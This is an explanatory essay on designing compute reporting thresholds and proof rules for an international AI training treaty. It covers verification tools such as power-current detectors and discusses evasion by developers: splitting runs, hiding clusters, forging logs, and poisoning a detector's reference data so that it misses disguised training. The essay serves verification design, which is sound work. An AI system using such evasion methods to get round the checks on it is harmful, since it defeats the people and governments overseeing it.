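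| Yearly fall in compute needed | Gap of 100 used up after | If the other factors take up 12 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 4.2 years | 1.9 years |
| 6 times | 2.6 years | 1.2 years |
| 10 times | 2.0 years | 11 months |
| 60 times | 1.1 years | 6 months |

Reviewing the reporting line once a year is therefore enough if the true figure is 6 or less, but the agency would have to review it every six months if the figure is 60.

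Progress may also come in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind current language models, alone cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2. A jump of that size between two reviews would raise the minimum gap to a factor of 86. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models unrestrained AI development, in which installed compute doubles every six months and better models speed up research. Going from an AI that can automate coding to one that makes research ten times as fast takes about 18 months in this model, and the second half of that progress takes only 3 months. At that pace, a review on a fixed date could easily come too late, so it would be safer to start one whenever a monitored run scored well above earlier runs of the same size.

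A treaty might slow these gains, because the Scher draft would ban most research into better methods. The cap alone could also slow them. *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, a guest article published by Epoch AI, found that the largest past advances needed a lot of compute to develop and test, which researchers under a cap would not have. Both effects would make a gap last longer, but nobody can measure either until a treaty is in force.

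If gains continue, the agency can lower the line, but there is a limit to how far. With threefold gains each year, the line would fall from 10^22 to 10^20 operations in 4.2 years, and a single H100 can perform 10^20 operations in 28 hours. Scher and colleagues point out that the largest cluster allowed outside monitored facilities would have to shrink at the same rate. Their limit of 16 chips would fall to one chip in about two and a half years.

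### How fast a run crosses the band

Scher and colleagues' times for 16 H100s can be scaled up to larger clusters, which are faster in proportion if they work as efficiently:

| H100 chips | Time to 10^22 FLOP | Time to 10^24 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 7.3 days | 2 years |
| 100 | 28 hours | 117 days |
| 1,000 | 2.8 hours | 12 days |
| 10,000 | 17 minutes | 28 hours |
| 100,000 | under 2 minutes | 2.8 hours |

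The same runs would take two and a half times as long with 16-bit operations at 40 per cent utilisation as with 8-bit operations at 50 per cent.

At a site with 10,000 chips, a run reaches the cap in 28 hours, so even a reporting line of zero would give inspectors no more time than that. If the rules allowed two weeks to report a run that had passed the line, the report could arrive almost 13 days after the run passed the cap. Notice must therefore come before the run starts, and a treaty has to fix the notice period in days. The reporting line determines only who has to give notice. A notice period of about a month would be little burden on developers, because they usually allocate the chips three to four weeks ahead.

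Limits on computing speed can add time by slowing the run itself. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, *A Narrow Path* would require a licence above 10^17 FLOP per second and ban anything above 10^19. A developer running at the upper limit would need just over three years to reach the plan's cap of 10^27 FLOP. Reaching a cap of 10^24 FLOP at 10^17 FLOP per second would take 116 days. But a speed limit also affects data centres that only run finished models for customers, unless inspectors can tell this use from training.

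### How many runs a low line would catch

A run of 10^22 FLOP costs about $10,000 on the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's figures, which is within the budget of a small company or a university laboratory. According to *From AGI to ASI*, a dollar buys about 1.5 times as much compute each year as the year before, so the same run would cost about $2,000 after four years.

Databases of models give only a minimum for the number of such runs. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* found 54 notable models above 10^23 FLOP up to 2023, and 19 above 10^24. These counts come from Epoch AI's list of notable models, which includes a model only if it meets at least one of several criteria, such as more than 1,000 citations, a training cost above $1 million or a million monthly users. A $10,000 model fails the cost test and rarely passes the others, and according to the study, this makes estimates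 near 10^22 unreliable.

In May 2025, Epoch AI counted at least 324 models trained with more than 10^23 FLOP and 33 with more than 10^25, which suggests that the number of models roughly triples for every tenfold reduction in training compute. If that pattern holds down to 10^22 FLOP, about 1,000 models were above that level. Like the counts it is based on, this estimate covers only known models and is a total over several years.

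An estimate based on the supply of chips gives a much larger number. One H100 takes about 117 days to perform 10^22 operations, so it could complete three runs of that size a year. If one in a thousand of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips did only these runs, and each was as fast as an H100, they would complete about 63,000 a year. The true figure could be anywhere from a few hundred to 63,000, so an inspectorate could not know in advance how many staff it needed. If a team could check 100 runs a year, the inspectorate would need ten teams for 1,000 runs and 630 teams for 63,000.

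Much of the extra work would come from experiments. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that research and development uses most of AI companies' compute, and a March 2026 headline in Epoch AI's *Our latest work* says that final training runs make up a minority of that spending. Suppose a developer trains a final model with 9 × 10^23 FLOP and spends twice as much on experiments that average 2 × 10^22. It would have to declare 90 experiments as well as the final run. Under the Scher draft, each would also need the inspectors' written approval.

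The band would also include ordinary commercial models. The two models in *Thomson* took 1.6 × 10^23 and 4.6 × 10^23 FLOP to train, so both would need approval. If their developers had started from models older than the treaty, the lower cap for further training would forbid both.

*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* considers a line that moves with the largest model trained so far. It forecasts that about 15 new models a year would come within a factor of 10 of the largest, with little change from 2025 to 2028. The number stays level because the largest model keeps growing. Under a cap, the largest lawful model would stop growing while more developers could afford to train one, so the number of models above a moving line would rise.

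### Sites too small to find

A lower line also requires reports from sites that inspectors would struggle to find themselves. Scher and colleagues expect that governments could easily find a data centre with 100,000 chips and could probably find one with 10,000. They are unsure about 1,000, and expect that finding one with fewer than 100 would be quite difficult.

Koopmanschap and Barten give figures for the cooling equipment that makes large sites stand out. A site with 10,000 chips draws about 10 megawatts and needs cooling towers, although it fits in a building of roughly 2,000 square metres. Only 3 per cent of American commercial buildings below 18,500 square metres have cooling towers. A site with 100 chips needs only packaged air conditioning, which 43 per cent of commercial buildings have.

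Electricity records also become less useful for smaller sites. Between 335 and 1,325 data centres worldwide draw more than 10 megawatts, so investigators could check them one by one. A site with 100 chips draws about 0.1 megawatts, as do millions of other commercial customers. These comparisons also assume that the owner is not trying to hide.

A concealed site with 10,000 chips would pass the draft treaty's cap in little more than a day, so satellites and power records cannot enforce that cap, wherever the reporting line is set. Scher and Thiergart add that an owner could link many separate clusters of 5,000 chips, each too small for satellites to detect reliably. They recommend tracking chips from the factory onwards instead of searching for buildings. Barnett suggests that internet providers could also look for the data traffic between linked clusters, but warns that skilled operators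 might disguise it.

The rule on chip clusters is a guide to how low the reporting line can usefully go. Sixteen chips, the most that an owner could keep outside a monitored facility, would reach about 4 × 10^22 FLOP in a month. A reporting line above that level would apply mainly to sites that inspectors can enter, while a lower line would rely on small owners to count and report their own compute. Under a cap of 10^24 FLOP, a line at 4 × 10^22 gives a gap of a factor of 25, somewhat less than the minimum of 36 needed to guard against evasion. A wider gap would bring in more reports, but many of the extra ones would come from people who weren't trying to evade the cap.

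### One line, two lines or a running total

The burden of a low reporting line depends mostly on what a developer has to do after crossing it. The Chemical Weapons Convention has a low line for declarations and a higher one for routine inspections, and an AI treaty could do the same. Above 10^22 FLOP, a developer would send a short notice with the dates, the chips, the planned FLOP and the model it was starting from. Above 10^23, it would need approval and have to admit inspectors.

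Suppose 900 runs a year fall between 10^22 and 10^24. If the number of runs triples with each tenfold reduction in size, about 220 of them are above 10^23.

| Design | Notices a year | Inspections a year | Parts needed to keep a run of 10^24 FLOP from inspection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspection above 10^22 | 900 | 900 | more than 100 |
| Inspection above 10^23 | 220 | 220 | more than 10 |
| Notice above 10^22, inspection above 10^23 | 900 | 220 | more than 10, with a notice for each unless it is below 10^22 |
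| The same two lines, applied to the total of related runs | 900 or more | 220 or more | no number of parts is enough without breaking the rules |

The second and third designs need equally few inspections, but the third gives the agency a chance to notice a split. A developer that divided a run into eleven parts of 9 × 10^22 would have to send eleven notices, each after the first naming the previous part as its starting point. Under the fourth design, the developer must add those parts together, and so would have to admit inspectors from the second part onwards. Splitting then drops out of the formula, so the minimum gap falls to 9 and an inspection line at 10^23 is low enough. The notice line can stay at 10^22, because it is there to provide the records inspectors use to add up the total.

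A rule on total compute has to define which runs to add together. The most natural test is descent, which counts every run that contributed to the model's present parameters. If a developer trains several copies of a model separately and then averages them, the compute for every copy counts. But the rule has to ignore compute used before the treaty. Otherwise, anyone who used a home computer to adjust a published model trained with 10^25 FLOP would have to report the change, because the original compute would count toward the total.

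Another test would add up everything that one developer trains within a year. This would catch a developer that disguises the connection between runs. It would also catch a laboratory that ran 100 unrelated experiments of 2 × 10^20 FLOP each, which would total 2 × 10^22 FLOP and cost about $20,000. The test is too broad to trigger a duty to admit inspectors, but it might be acceptable for a one-page yearly notice.

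The Scher draft has rules against splitting up chips but none against splitting up training runs. Owners may not rotate small groups of chips among sites to defeat monitoring, and governments may not break up clusters so that they fall outside the definition. The European Union does add up the compute that a company spends on its own model. According to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025), smaller and more efficient versions of a general-purpose model also count as general-purpose if the larger model did. A treaty could apply this idea to distillation, which a rule based on descent would miss because the small model starts with new parameters. A model trained on the outputs of a declared model would then need a declaration too, however little compute its own training took.

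Both rules depend on records that only the developer has. Ansari notes that under current AI rules, regulators have no independent technical means of detecting distillation or divided training. To enforce a treaty that relied on totals, inspectors would have to trace a model back through its saved copies, but a developer that had stayed below the notice line might not have kept any. The treaty would therefore also have to require developers to keep saved copies and compute logs for runs too small to declare.

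## What a prior declaration changes when a run is disputed

Suppose one government accuses another of letting a developer cross the cap. The accused government denies it, and neither can measure the run exactly. The outcome then depends on who has to prove what, how convincingly, and from which records. A declaration filed before the run can change all three if the treaty specifies how.

### Four questions in one phrase

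People use "burden of proof" for several rules that a treaty can set separately:

- **Who must bring evidence first?** A government might have to hand over chip logs on request, even if it does not have to convince anyone of anything.
- **Who must persuade?** If the evidence leaves the judges undecided, the side with this burden loses.
- **How strong must the proof be?** The standard can range from "more likely than not" to "beyond reasonable doubt".
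- **What follows if a record is missing?** Judges may ignore the gap, infer that the record would have hurt the side that should have kept it, or presume the disputed fact until that side disproves it.

*Consistency in the ICJ's Approach to the Standard of Proof* (2022) notes that a party discharges the burden of persuasion only by meeting the standard of proof.

### The default between states

The International Court of Justice, the UN's court for disputes between governments, puts the burden of persuasion on whoever asserts a fact. In *Pulp Mills on the River Uruguay (Argentina v. Uruguay)* (2010), Argentina complained about two mills that Uruguay had authorised beside their shared river. It argued that the countries' river treaty took a precautionary approach, so Uruguay had to prove that the mill already operating would do no significant harm. The judges held that precaution could help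 them interpret the treaty but did not reverse the burden. They added that the accused state should still supply evidence it holds that could help settle the case.

If the drafters of a compute treaty want developers to prove their compliance, they have to write that requirement into the text. They cannot rely on the danger of AI to shift the burden of proof.

The rule is harsh on an accuser who cannot see the evidence, and the court relaxed it in an older case. In October 1946 two British destroyers struck mines in the Corfu Channel, in Albanian waters. Britain claimed that Yugoslav ships had laid the mines with Albania's connivance, and its witness said he had seen mines being loaded onto two of those ships. The ICJ (1949) rejected the claim because such a serious charge required more certainty. Britain also argued that Albania must at least have known about the mines, whoever laid them.

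The judges refused to presume that Albania knew of the mines merely because it controlled the waters. But they accepted that a state's exclusive control of its territory often leaves the victim without direct proof, so the victim may rely more freely on inference, provided the inferences leave "no room for reasonable doubt". Albania had watched the channel closely and fired towards British ships. The nearest mine lay 500 metres from the shore, and the minelayers would have spent at least two hours within sight of Albanian lookouts. On this evidence, the court held Albania responsible.

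*Corfu Channel Case*, an American editorial comment on the judgment, argued that the court's use of inferences shifted the burden of proof in practice. Formally the burden stayed with Britain, which would have lost if the inferences had left a reasonable doubt. But the court also said that a state may have to explain an unlawful act on its territory, and cannot simply plead ignorance. A government whose data centre comes under suspicion is in much the same position as Albania, because it controls the building, the logs and the staff.

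The standard of proof is less predictable. *Annexe 4* (2015), a legal submission, counts at least five standards in the court's decisions and notes that parties learn which one applies only from the judgment. The United States and China do not accept the court's general jurisdiction, so a dispute over compute would more likely go to the treaty's own council. Council members would need a standard fixed in advance even more than judges do, because they would be judging their allies and rivals.

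### One run, three disputes

In this example, a treaty caps training runs at 10^24 FLOP and sets a reporting line at 10^22 FLOP. It requires declarations and logs but leaves the ICJ's default rules in place. A rival government concludes from power records that 1,500 H100s were busy for 25 days. At 40 per cent utilisation, they would have performed 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP, though this estimate could be off by a factor of 2. The developer says that the chips trained a model for just under 12 days, using 6 × 10^23 FLOP, and then served customers.

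| | Declared at 6 × 10^23, logs kept | Not declared | Declared at 6 × 10^23, logs lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breach that is easy to prove | none | failure to report | failure to keep records |
| Who must persuade about the cap | the accuser | the accuser | the accuser |
| What the accused government should produce | the logs, and access to check them | an explanation of what the chips did | substitutes, such as saved copies of the model |
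| Inference from the gap in the record | none | against the developer | depends on why the logs are missing |

If the developer declared the run and kept its logs, the dispute narrows to what the chips did from day 12 to day 25. Inspectors can compare the logs with the customers' traffic and with saved copies of the model. If all three agree, the accuser needs evidence that someone forged the records or that a different run took place.

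If nobody declared the run, the accuser can easily show a failure to report. It must still persuade the council that the run crossed the cap, although the Corfu Channel judgment lets the accuser rely on inferences from the developer's silence and the government's control of the site. The developer may produce logs, but it has had time to prepare them and did not commit itself to a figure before the accusation.

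Disputes are hardest to resolve when the logs are lost. The declaration proves that the developer claimed 6 × 10^23 FLOP before anyone accused it, but not that the claim was true. The loss should count heavily against the developer if one run's logs were deleted a week after an inspection request, but only slightly if a fire destroyed a whole building's records. Iraq failed to document weapons it had destroyed, which is a reason not to treat missing records as proof of what they would have contained.

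### How much the evidence should move an observer

A simple calculation puts rough numbers on these cases. It uses odds, which are the chance that something is true divided by the chance that it is false, and multiplies them by a ratio for each piece of evidence:

new odds = old odds × (chance of this evidence if the run crossed the cap ÷ chance of it if the run did not)

All the inputs below are assumptions, except the ratio for the estimate, which follows from the error factor.

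- One such run in ten crosses the cap, so the starting odds are 1 to 9.
- The run used either 6 × 10^23 or 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP. The lower figure is 2.19 standard deviations below the estimate, so the estimate is e^(2.19² ÷ 2), or 10.9, times as likely if the higher figure is true.
- Of developers that obey the cap, 90 in 100 declare. Of those that break it, 30 in 100 file a false declaration.
- When inspectors ask for the logs of a declared run, 90 in 100 lawful developers have logs that support the declaration and 5 have lost them. Among violators, 15 have convincing forgeries and 25 claim to have lost their logs. The rest have logs that contradict the declaration.

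For the declared run with good logs, the odds are 1/9 × 10.9 × 30/90 × 15/90 = 0.067, or a probability of about 6 per cent. The table also shows the results if only one run in a hundred crosses the cap.

| Evidence | Chance the run crossed the cap, if 1 in 10 do | If 1 in 100 do |
|---|---|---|
| Outside estimate alone | 55% | 10% |
| Declared, logs support the figure | 6% | 0.6% |
| Not declared | 89% | 44% |
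| Declared, logs lost | 67% | 16% |

The undeclared run looks worst in both columns, but the evidence does not remove reasonable doubt in either. The result also depends heavily on the starting figure, which has to be the share among all runs, including undisputed ones. If an agency estimated the compute of 1,000 lawful runs that each used 6 × 10^23 FLOP, about 14 of the estimates would be 1.3 × 10^24 or more by chance.

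The result for lost logs depends on how often honest developers lose theirs. If honest developers lost logs as often as violators do, the loss would not be evidence either way, and the figure would fall from 67 to 29 per cent. A treaty can make missing logs stronger evidence of a violation by making honest loss rare, for example by requiring a second copy at another site.

A developer that files nothing can also choose later what figure to claim. One that declared 6 × 10^23 has to defend that number even though it fits the outside estimate badly, while one that declared nothing can claim 9 × 10^23, which fits much better and lowers the 89 per cent to 57. Declaring therefore weakens an honest developer's position somewhat, and only good logs can make up for that.

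At these probabilities, a council has options between conviction and acquittal. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) sets out increasingly severe responses to ambiguous findings. Inspectors could ask for clarification, investigate one site more closely, or demand access to material they would not normally see. In an extreme case, they could have the chips switched off while they investigate. A 16 per cent chance of a breach could justify a close look at the developer's billing records, and 67 per cent might justify a pause, but neither would justify announcing that a state had broken the treaty.

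### A breach that does not depend on the cap

The reporting line's main benefit is that it lets the council reach a firm finding about the undeclared run, which is estimated at 130 times the line, without deciding whether the run crossed the cap. *Pulp Mills* is a good precedent. Uruguay issued the first environmental permits for the mills without informing the river commission it shared with Argentina. The ICJ held by thirteen votes to one that Uruguay had breached its duties to inform, notify and negotiate. It held by eleven votes to three that Uruguay had not breached its duty to protect the river, because Argentina had no conclusive evidence of damage. The court explained that the two sets of duties are linked, but that a state must answer for each separately.

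But the remedy was weak. The court held that its own finding was sufficient satisfaction for Argentina, and refused to order compensation or the dismantling of Botnia's mill, the only one in operation. If the only penalty for an undeclared training run is a public rebuke, a developer that plans to cross the cap will accept it. The treaty therefore needs its own penalty for failing to report, such as suspending training at the site until inspectors have accounted for every chip.

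A harsher option is to presume that an undeclared run crossed the cap unless the developer proves otherwise. Baker and colleagues note that a treaty could treat a refusal to cooperate with verification as a sign of an underlying violation, as happens in nuclear non-proliferation, and also as a violation in itself. Presuming a violation removes the advantage of not declaring and puts the burden of proof on the developer, who has the logs. The EU already uses a presumption for models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, though it concerns a model's capabilities, not the amount of compute.

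But the presumption would also catch developers who forgot to declare. Under the assumptions above, 10 in 100 lawful developers fail to declare, and the early years of the chemical treaty suggest that honest omissions can be common. Applying the presumption only above, say, 3 × 10^23 FLOP would spare small laboratories, since a run near the reporting line cannot plausibly have reached the cap. Developers also need a real chance to rebut the presumption, which the draft treaty does not offer for its presumption about superintelligence.

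### Where a declaration does not settle the matter

Whether a run crossed the reporting line can be disputed, just as it can at the cap. If the outside estimate of an undeclared run is 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, a lawful run exactly at the line would produce an estimate at least that high about 23 per cent of the time. The developer may also say that the chips were serving customers, or that there were several small runs. The stakes are usually lower than in a dispute over the cap. But if the treaty presumes that every undeclared run broke the cap, the stakes are the same and the reporting line has not helped.

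False declarations are a more serious problem. In the calculation, an unchecked declaration lowers the probability of a breach from 55 to 29 per cent only because violators were assumed to declare less often than other developers. Once violators notice that declaring makes inspectors less suspicious, more of them will declare. If they declare as often as everyone else, inspectors learn nothing from a declaration until they have checked the logs. Baker and colleagues separate two tasks for inspectors: confirming that the declared work happened as described, and confirming that there was no other work. An accurate declaration of 6 × 10^23 FLOP does not help with the second task if the developer trained a larger model in an unlisted building.

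A declaration also cannot decide which operations count. If the developer used 6 × 10^23 FLOP on the final model and 5 × 10^23 on generating private training data with another model, both governments may accept both figures and still disagree about whether the total is 6 × 10^23 or 1.1 × 10^24. If the declaration lists each item separately, the disagreement at least comes up before the run starts, when the agency can rule on it and the developer can change its plan.

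### Protection for those who disclose

The US Clean Water Act shows how such a ruling could protect the developer. The Act bars factories and sewage works from discharging pollutants into rivers without a permit. Under its permit shield provision, a holder that complies with its permit counts as complying with most of the Act, so neither the government nor a citizens' group can sue it over the discharge.

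A permit cannot list every pollutant in waste water, and American courts have extended the shield to some unlisted ones. In *Piney Run Preservation Association v. County Commissioners of Carroll County* (2001), a citizens' group sued over warm water from a Maryland sewage works. A federal appeals court ruled for the county because the county had disclosed the heat in its permit application and the regulator could reasonably have expected the discharge. In *Southern Appalachian Mountain Stewards v. A & G Coal Corporation* (2014), the same court refused to protect a Virginia coal company that had discharged selenium, because the company had not told the regulator whether selenium was present.

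Under a similar rule in a compute treaty, the developer in the example would declare both the 6 × 10^23 and the 5 × 10^23, and explain why it thinks only the former counts. The agency would have a fixed period to object. If it did not object in time, no government could later count the generated data to accuse the developer of breaking the cap. A developer that had left the data out of its declaration would have no such protection. This protection, unlike a penalty alone, gives lawful developers a reason to disclose disputable items.

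The shield could also protect a questionable run merely because an understaffed agency failed to read the file, and a rival government might not accept that the agency's mistake binds it. The Clean Water Act's shield excludes certain standards for toxic pollutants that endanger health. A treaty could likewise shield a developer from penalties but let the agency stop a run that turned out to be dangerous.

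The terms must also be specific. In *City and County of San Francisco v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2025), the Supreme Court struck down permit conditions that made the city answerable for the quality of the water it discharged into, without telling it what to do. The court reasoned in part that such conditions would destroy the value of the permit shield. A clearance for a training run "provided it stays within the treaty" would have the same defect.

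### What a declaration needs to contain

A short notice may be enough to start with. In *Pulp Mills*, the court held that Uruguay's initial notice had to let the river commission decide whether its procedure applied to the mills, not what their effect on the river would be. To serve as evidence in a later dispute, though, a declaration needs details that somebody can check:

- the date of filing, confirmed by the agency, and the planned start and end of the run;
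- the site, and the type, number and serial numbers of the chips;
- the number format, the expected utilisation and the planned FLOP;
- the operations that the developer has counted and those it has left out, with an amount for each;
- the model from which training starts, if it is not a new one;
- hashes of the training code and data.

A hash is a short string that a program calculates from a file. Any change to the file produces a different string, and nobody can work out the contents from the string. A developer can therefore submit a hash and keep the data secret. If inspectors later ask for the data, they can recalculate the hash to check whether it is the original.

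During the run, the developer would add to its declaration hashes of its logs and of copies of the model saved at regular intervals. Someone who wanted to hide the last 13 days of training would then have to invent a consistent series of hashes while the run was still going, without knowing what inspectors would ask for.

To repeat part of a run, inspectors need more than the code and data. Baker and colleagues list reasons why two runs of the same finished model can give different answers, and some of these affect training too. Programs use random numbers, so the operator has to record the starting values, or seeds, that generate them. Some models process an input differently depending on the other inputs in the same batch, so inspectors have to repeat whole batches. Rounding errors can also depend on the order in which a chip adds numbers.

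Baker and colleagues estimate that storing the data users send to a large model would add about 0.01 per cent or less to the cost of processing it. Privacy is a harder problem, since the data may include medical records or state secrets. They suggest that an inspectorate could pick a random sample from a list of hashes of the data, without seeing the contents, and the operator would then keep only the sampled data.

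### Checks that exist for declared runs

Most of the technology that could test a declaration is still experimental. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals, of which three would have inspectors rerun declared work and four would use cryptographic proofs of training. Rerunning the work requires a data centre that both governments trust not to leak the developer's code, which Scher and Thiergart say would be difficult to achieve. They also say that the vast majority of the methods they reviewed need years of research.

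Another proposal, *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026), would have the inspectorate hash and timestamp all traffic entering and leaving a data centre. The operator would later have to show that its declared work accounts for that traffic. This could expose undeclared work in a known data centre, but the method does not look for hidden data centres.

Electricity sensors have produced the most encouraging results. In April 2026 Ansari wrote that nobody had systematically tested whether software could use such signals to recognise training that an operator had disguised. Kimpson (2026) reports in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* that two teams have since published tests. Their programs identified undisguised training with 97 and 98 per cent accuracy, but detected as little as 43 and 48 per cent of some disguised training that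 they had not been trained to recognise. One team raised its detection rate to at least 98 per cent with an additional test.

Kimpson tried a different approach that needs no examples of training. He clamped a current probe to the power supply of a single H200, a newer Nvidia chip, and recorded the current while the chip did work that an operator might declare: answering queries, reading prompts and standing idle. A program learned these patterns and raised an alarm at anything else. In a day of recordings, it detected all 188 episodes of training hidden among declared work, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours.

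The method can fail if the operator corrupts the reference recordings. Kimpson added 18 five-second samples of training to the 340 samples that set the alarm threshold, and the program then missed one of the disguised training runs completely. It raised no extra false alarms and still caught undisguised training, so an inspector who checked only those two things would have thought it worked. Kimpson also found that the program missed training once its reference recordings of permitted work included enough training samples.

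That is awkward for a declaration band, where the declared work is itself training. An inspectorate might need one reference for the declared days and another for the rest, so that training after the twelfth day still raises an alarm. The experiment used one chip and a model of 168 million parameters, tiny by current standards, and the operator did not adapt its disguises to the detector.

Another difficulty is that Baker and colleagues designed their checks for thousands of chips working for several months, and warn that much smaller violations could be lost in the margins of error. At 40 per cent utilisation, 2,000 H100s complete about 4 × 10^24 FLOP in two months, four times the cap in the example.

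Checks that rely less on technology are available sooner. Scher and Thiergart think governments could begin physical inspections immediately, with inspectors counting chips and installing cameras. Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programmes and staff interviews fairly simple to set up, although they can't say how well either would work against a government that pressures its employees. For the run on 1,500 chips, an inspectorate today would depend mainly on the developer's logs, the customers' records and interviews with the engineers about what the machines did after the twelfth day.
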